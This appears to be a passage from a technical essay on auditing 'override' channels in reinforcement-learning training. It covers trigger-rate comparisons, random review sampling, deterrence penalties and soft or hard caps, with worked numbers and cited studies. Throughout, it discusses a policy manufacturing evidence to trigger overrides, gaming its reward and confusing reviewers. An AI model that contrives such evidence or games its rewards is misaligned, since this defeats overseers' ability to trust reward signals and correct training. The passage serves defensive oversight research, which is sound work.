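A team can run the frozen starting model on the same prompts as the current policy and compare how often each triggers the override. It should do this separately for easy and hard prompts, because the policy has the most to gain from manufacturing evidence where it performs badly. Suppose hard prompts are a tenth of the data, and their trigger rate rises from 3% to 25% while the rate on easy prompts stays at 1%. The overall rate rises only from 1.2% to 3.4%, which is easy to overlook. Sorting the prompts by the starting model's success rate keeps the groups fixed as the policy improves.

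The comparison needs enough data. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error with 1,000 outputs is about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 2% would stand out. With 100 outputs, the standard error is about 1 point, and the same rise could easily be chance.

A rise in the override rate may also reflect genuine evidence. In the cheating benchmark from December 2025, for example, a good detector should have raised far more flags as cheating spread. A steady rate doesn't rule out manufactured evidence either, because a policy may trigger the override less often by accident and more often by habit as it improves, and the two changes can cancel out. The comparison also assumes that the starting model is honest, but earlier training may already have taught it to confuse reviewers.

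### Auditing a random share of overrides

To estimate what share of overrides are genuine, somebody has to examine a random sample closely enough to decide whether the objective was really wrong in each case. A small sample is enough to detect a large drop in that share. If 81% of overrides are genuine, a sample of 20 should contain about 16 genuine ones, compared with three or four if the share is 17%. Telling 81% from 73% is much harder, since even 100 reviews leave a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

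The same reviews give an estimate of the false-trigger rate. If a share $T$ of all outputs trigger the override, reviewers find a share $g$ of the triggers genuine, and the objective is wrong for a share $\pi$ of outputs, the rate is

$$\frac{T(1-g)}{1-\pi}$$

With $T=23\%$, $g=17.4\%$ and $\pi=5\%$, this gives 20%. The unknown $\pi$ matters little while it is small. Leaving it out gives 19%.

The estimate goes out of date quickly. If the false-trigger rate climbs evenly from 1% to 20% over 100 training steps, the override no longer meets the judges' average for clear and convincing evidence after three steps. A team that reviews a sample every 50 steps would find that only about 29% of the latest triggers are genuine, and would already have trained on the earlier ones. Delayed overrides, which apply only to later training, give reviewers time to finish before an override affects any reward.

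Random reviews can also deter a policy from contriving triggers, but only if the reviews are frequent or the penalty is large. Suppose a successful trigger earns a reward of 0.6, an honest attempt on a hard prompt averages 0.1, and a contrived trigger earns 0 if reviewers examine it. Reviewers would have to examine more than 83% of triggers to remove the gain from contriving them. If a contrived trigger earned −1 when caught, they would have to examine about 31%, and at −5 about 9%. These figures assume that reviewers always recognise a contrived trigger and that their verdict arrives before the update. If reviewers mistook an honest output for a contrived one, it would also receive the −5 penalty.

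#### Which outputs to audit

Work on organ transplants supports auditing overrides more than refusals. American transplant centres must regularly report how ill their patients are, and sicker patients get priority for a liver. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites records showing that centres report a change promptly when it raises a patient's priority, but wait until the deadline when it lowers the patient's priority. In the paper's model, where testing is costly and the agent can withhold results, the best policy often asks for more evidence when earlier reports favour what the agent wants. For a policy in training, that would mean auditing most closely the overrides where the fallback earned much more reward than the objective would have.

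However, their agent can hide evidence but can't fake it, so a further test always reveals the truth. A reviewer who asks a policy for a longer explanation may just get a more persuasive one, so the audit has to use something the policy didn't write, such as new tests or an independent solution.

Auditing only overrides also misses every fault that doesn't trigger one. In the original example, the objective is wrong for about 1% of the outputs below the threshold, so reviewers would need to check around 100 of those to find one case. This takes a lot of reviewer time, but it is the only way to notice that the share of real faults the override catches has fallen from 80%. Reviewing only triggered cases is also weak because the policy influences how many there are. In the example, the number of triggers grows nearly fivefold, and a team that reviewed them all would have to rush. *On the Optimal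 Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) finds that the best threshold depends on whether cases come from random audits or from investigations of an observed harm.

A clean record is not a good reason to stop auditing. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, an employer who can't commit to a testing plan tests a worker less and less intensively as probation goes on. If she can commit, she does best to keep the test constant, even when she is nearly certain about the worker. A training team can make that commitment by writing a fixed audit rate into the program.

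### Capping the share of overrides

A cap on overrides limits the damage while reviewers catch up. A hard cap allows overrides on at most a fixed share of outputs. A soft cap reduces the reward for the fallback as the share of overrides grows. *To Answer or to Abstain* tests a soft cap with search agents that are allowed to refuse to answer.

The method turns an earlier checkpoint's success rate $p$ on each question into a more optimistic figure, $p^{0.2}$ in the best setting, so that a success rate of 30% counts as 79%. The base reward for refusing is 1 minus that figure, here 0.21. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Averaging the base reward over a batch also gives the share of refusals to expect, $\mu$. When the actual share $a$ is higher, the reward for refusing falls to

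$$R_{\text{base}}-\frac{a-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(R_{\text{base}}+1)$$

In a batch of such questions, the expected share of refusals is 21%. If the agent refuses 35% of the time, refusing earns no more than a wrong answer, and at 60% it earns about −0.38. If the agent refuses less often than expected, the reward rises.

When agents were trained from scratch, without earlier fine-tuning on searches, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led them to refuse 99.9% of questions, which shows why a limit was necessary. With the adjusted reward, they refused 24.6%. They answered 45.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 49.3% when refusing earned nothing, but the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 50.0% to 59.1%. Refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 training steps.

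The advantage was smaller for agents that had first learned from 5,000 example searches, and these agents didn't collapse under a fixed reward. With a fixed reward of 0.2, they refused 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly, while an adjusted agent that refused 22.5% answered 50.9% correctly. The main tests use one 7-billion-parameter model. They also change the question-by-question reward and the batch adjustment together, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the cap.

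For an override channel, the expected share could be the starting model's trigger rate on the same prompts. The cap would then stop the policy from overusing the override without anyone having to decide which triggers were contrived, but it wouldn't favour the genuine ones either. Suppose 23% of outputs trigger the override and only 17% of those triggers are genuine. If a hard cap grants the override to 5% of outputs, chosen at random from those that trigger it, genuine overrides fall from about 4% of all outputs to less than 1%. A soft cap has a similar drawback, because an honest report receives less reward whenever other outputs in the batch trigger the override too often.

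A policy can also manufacture evidence to trigger overrides up to the cap, and a sudden real fault can require more overrides than the cap allows. If a software update breaks 15% of the tests overnight, a 5% cap keeps the policy training on most of the broken ones. When the share of overrides reaches the cap, pausing training on the affected prompts and auditing them would be safer than automatically returning to the specified objective.
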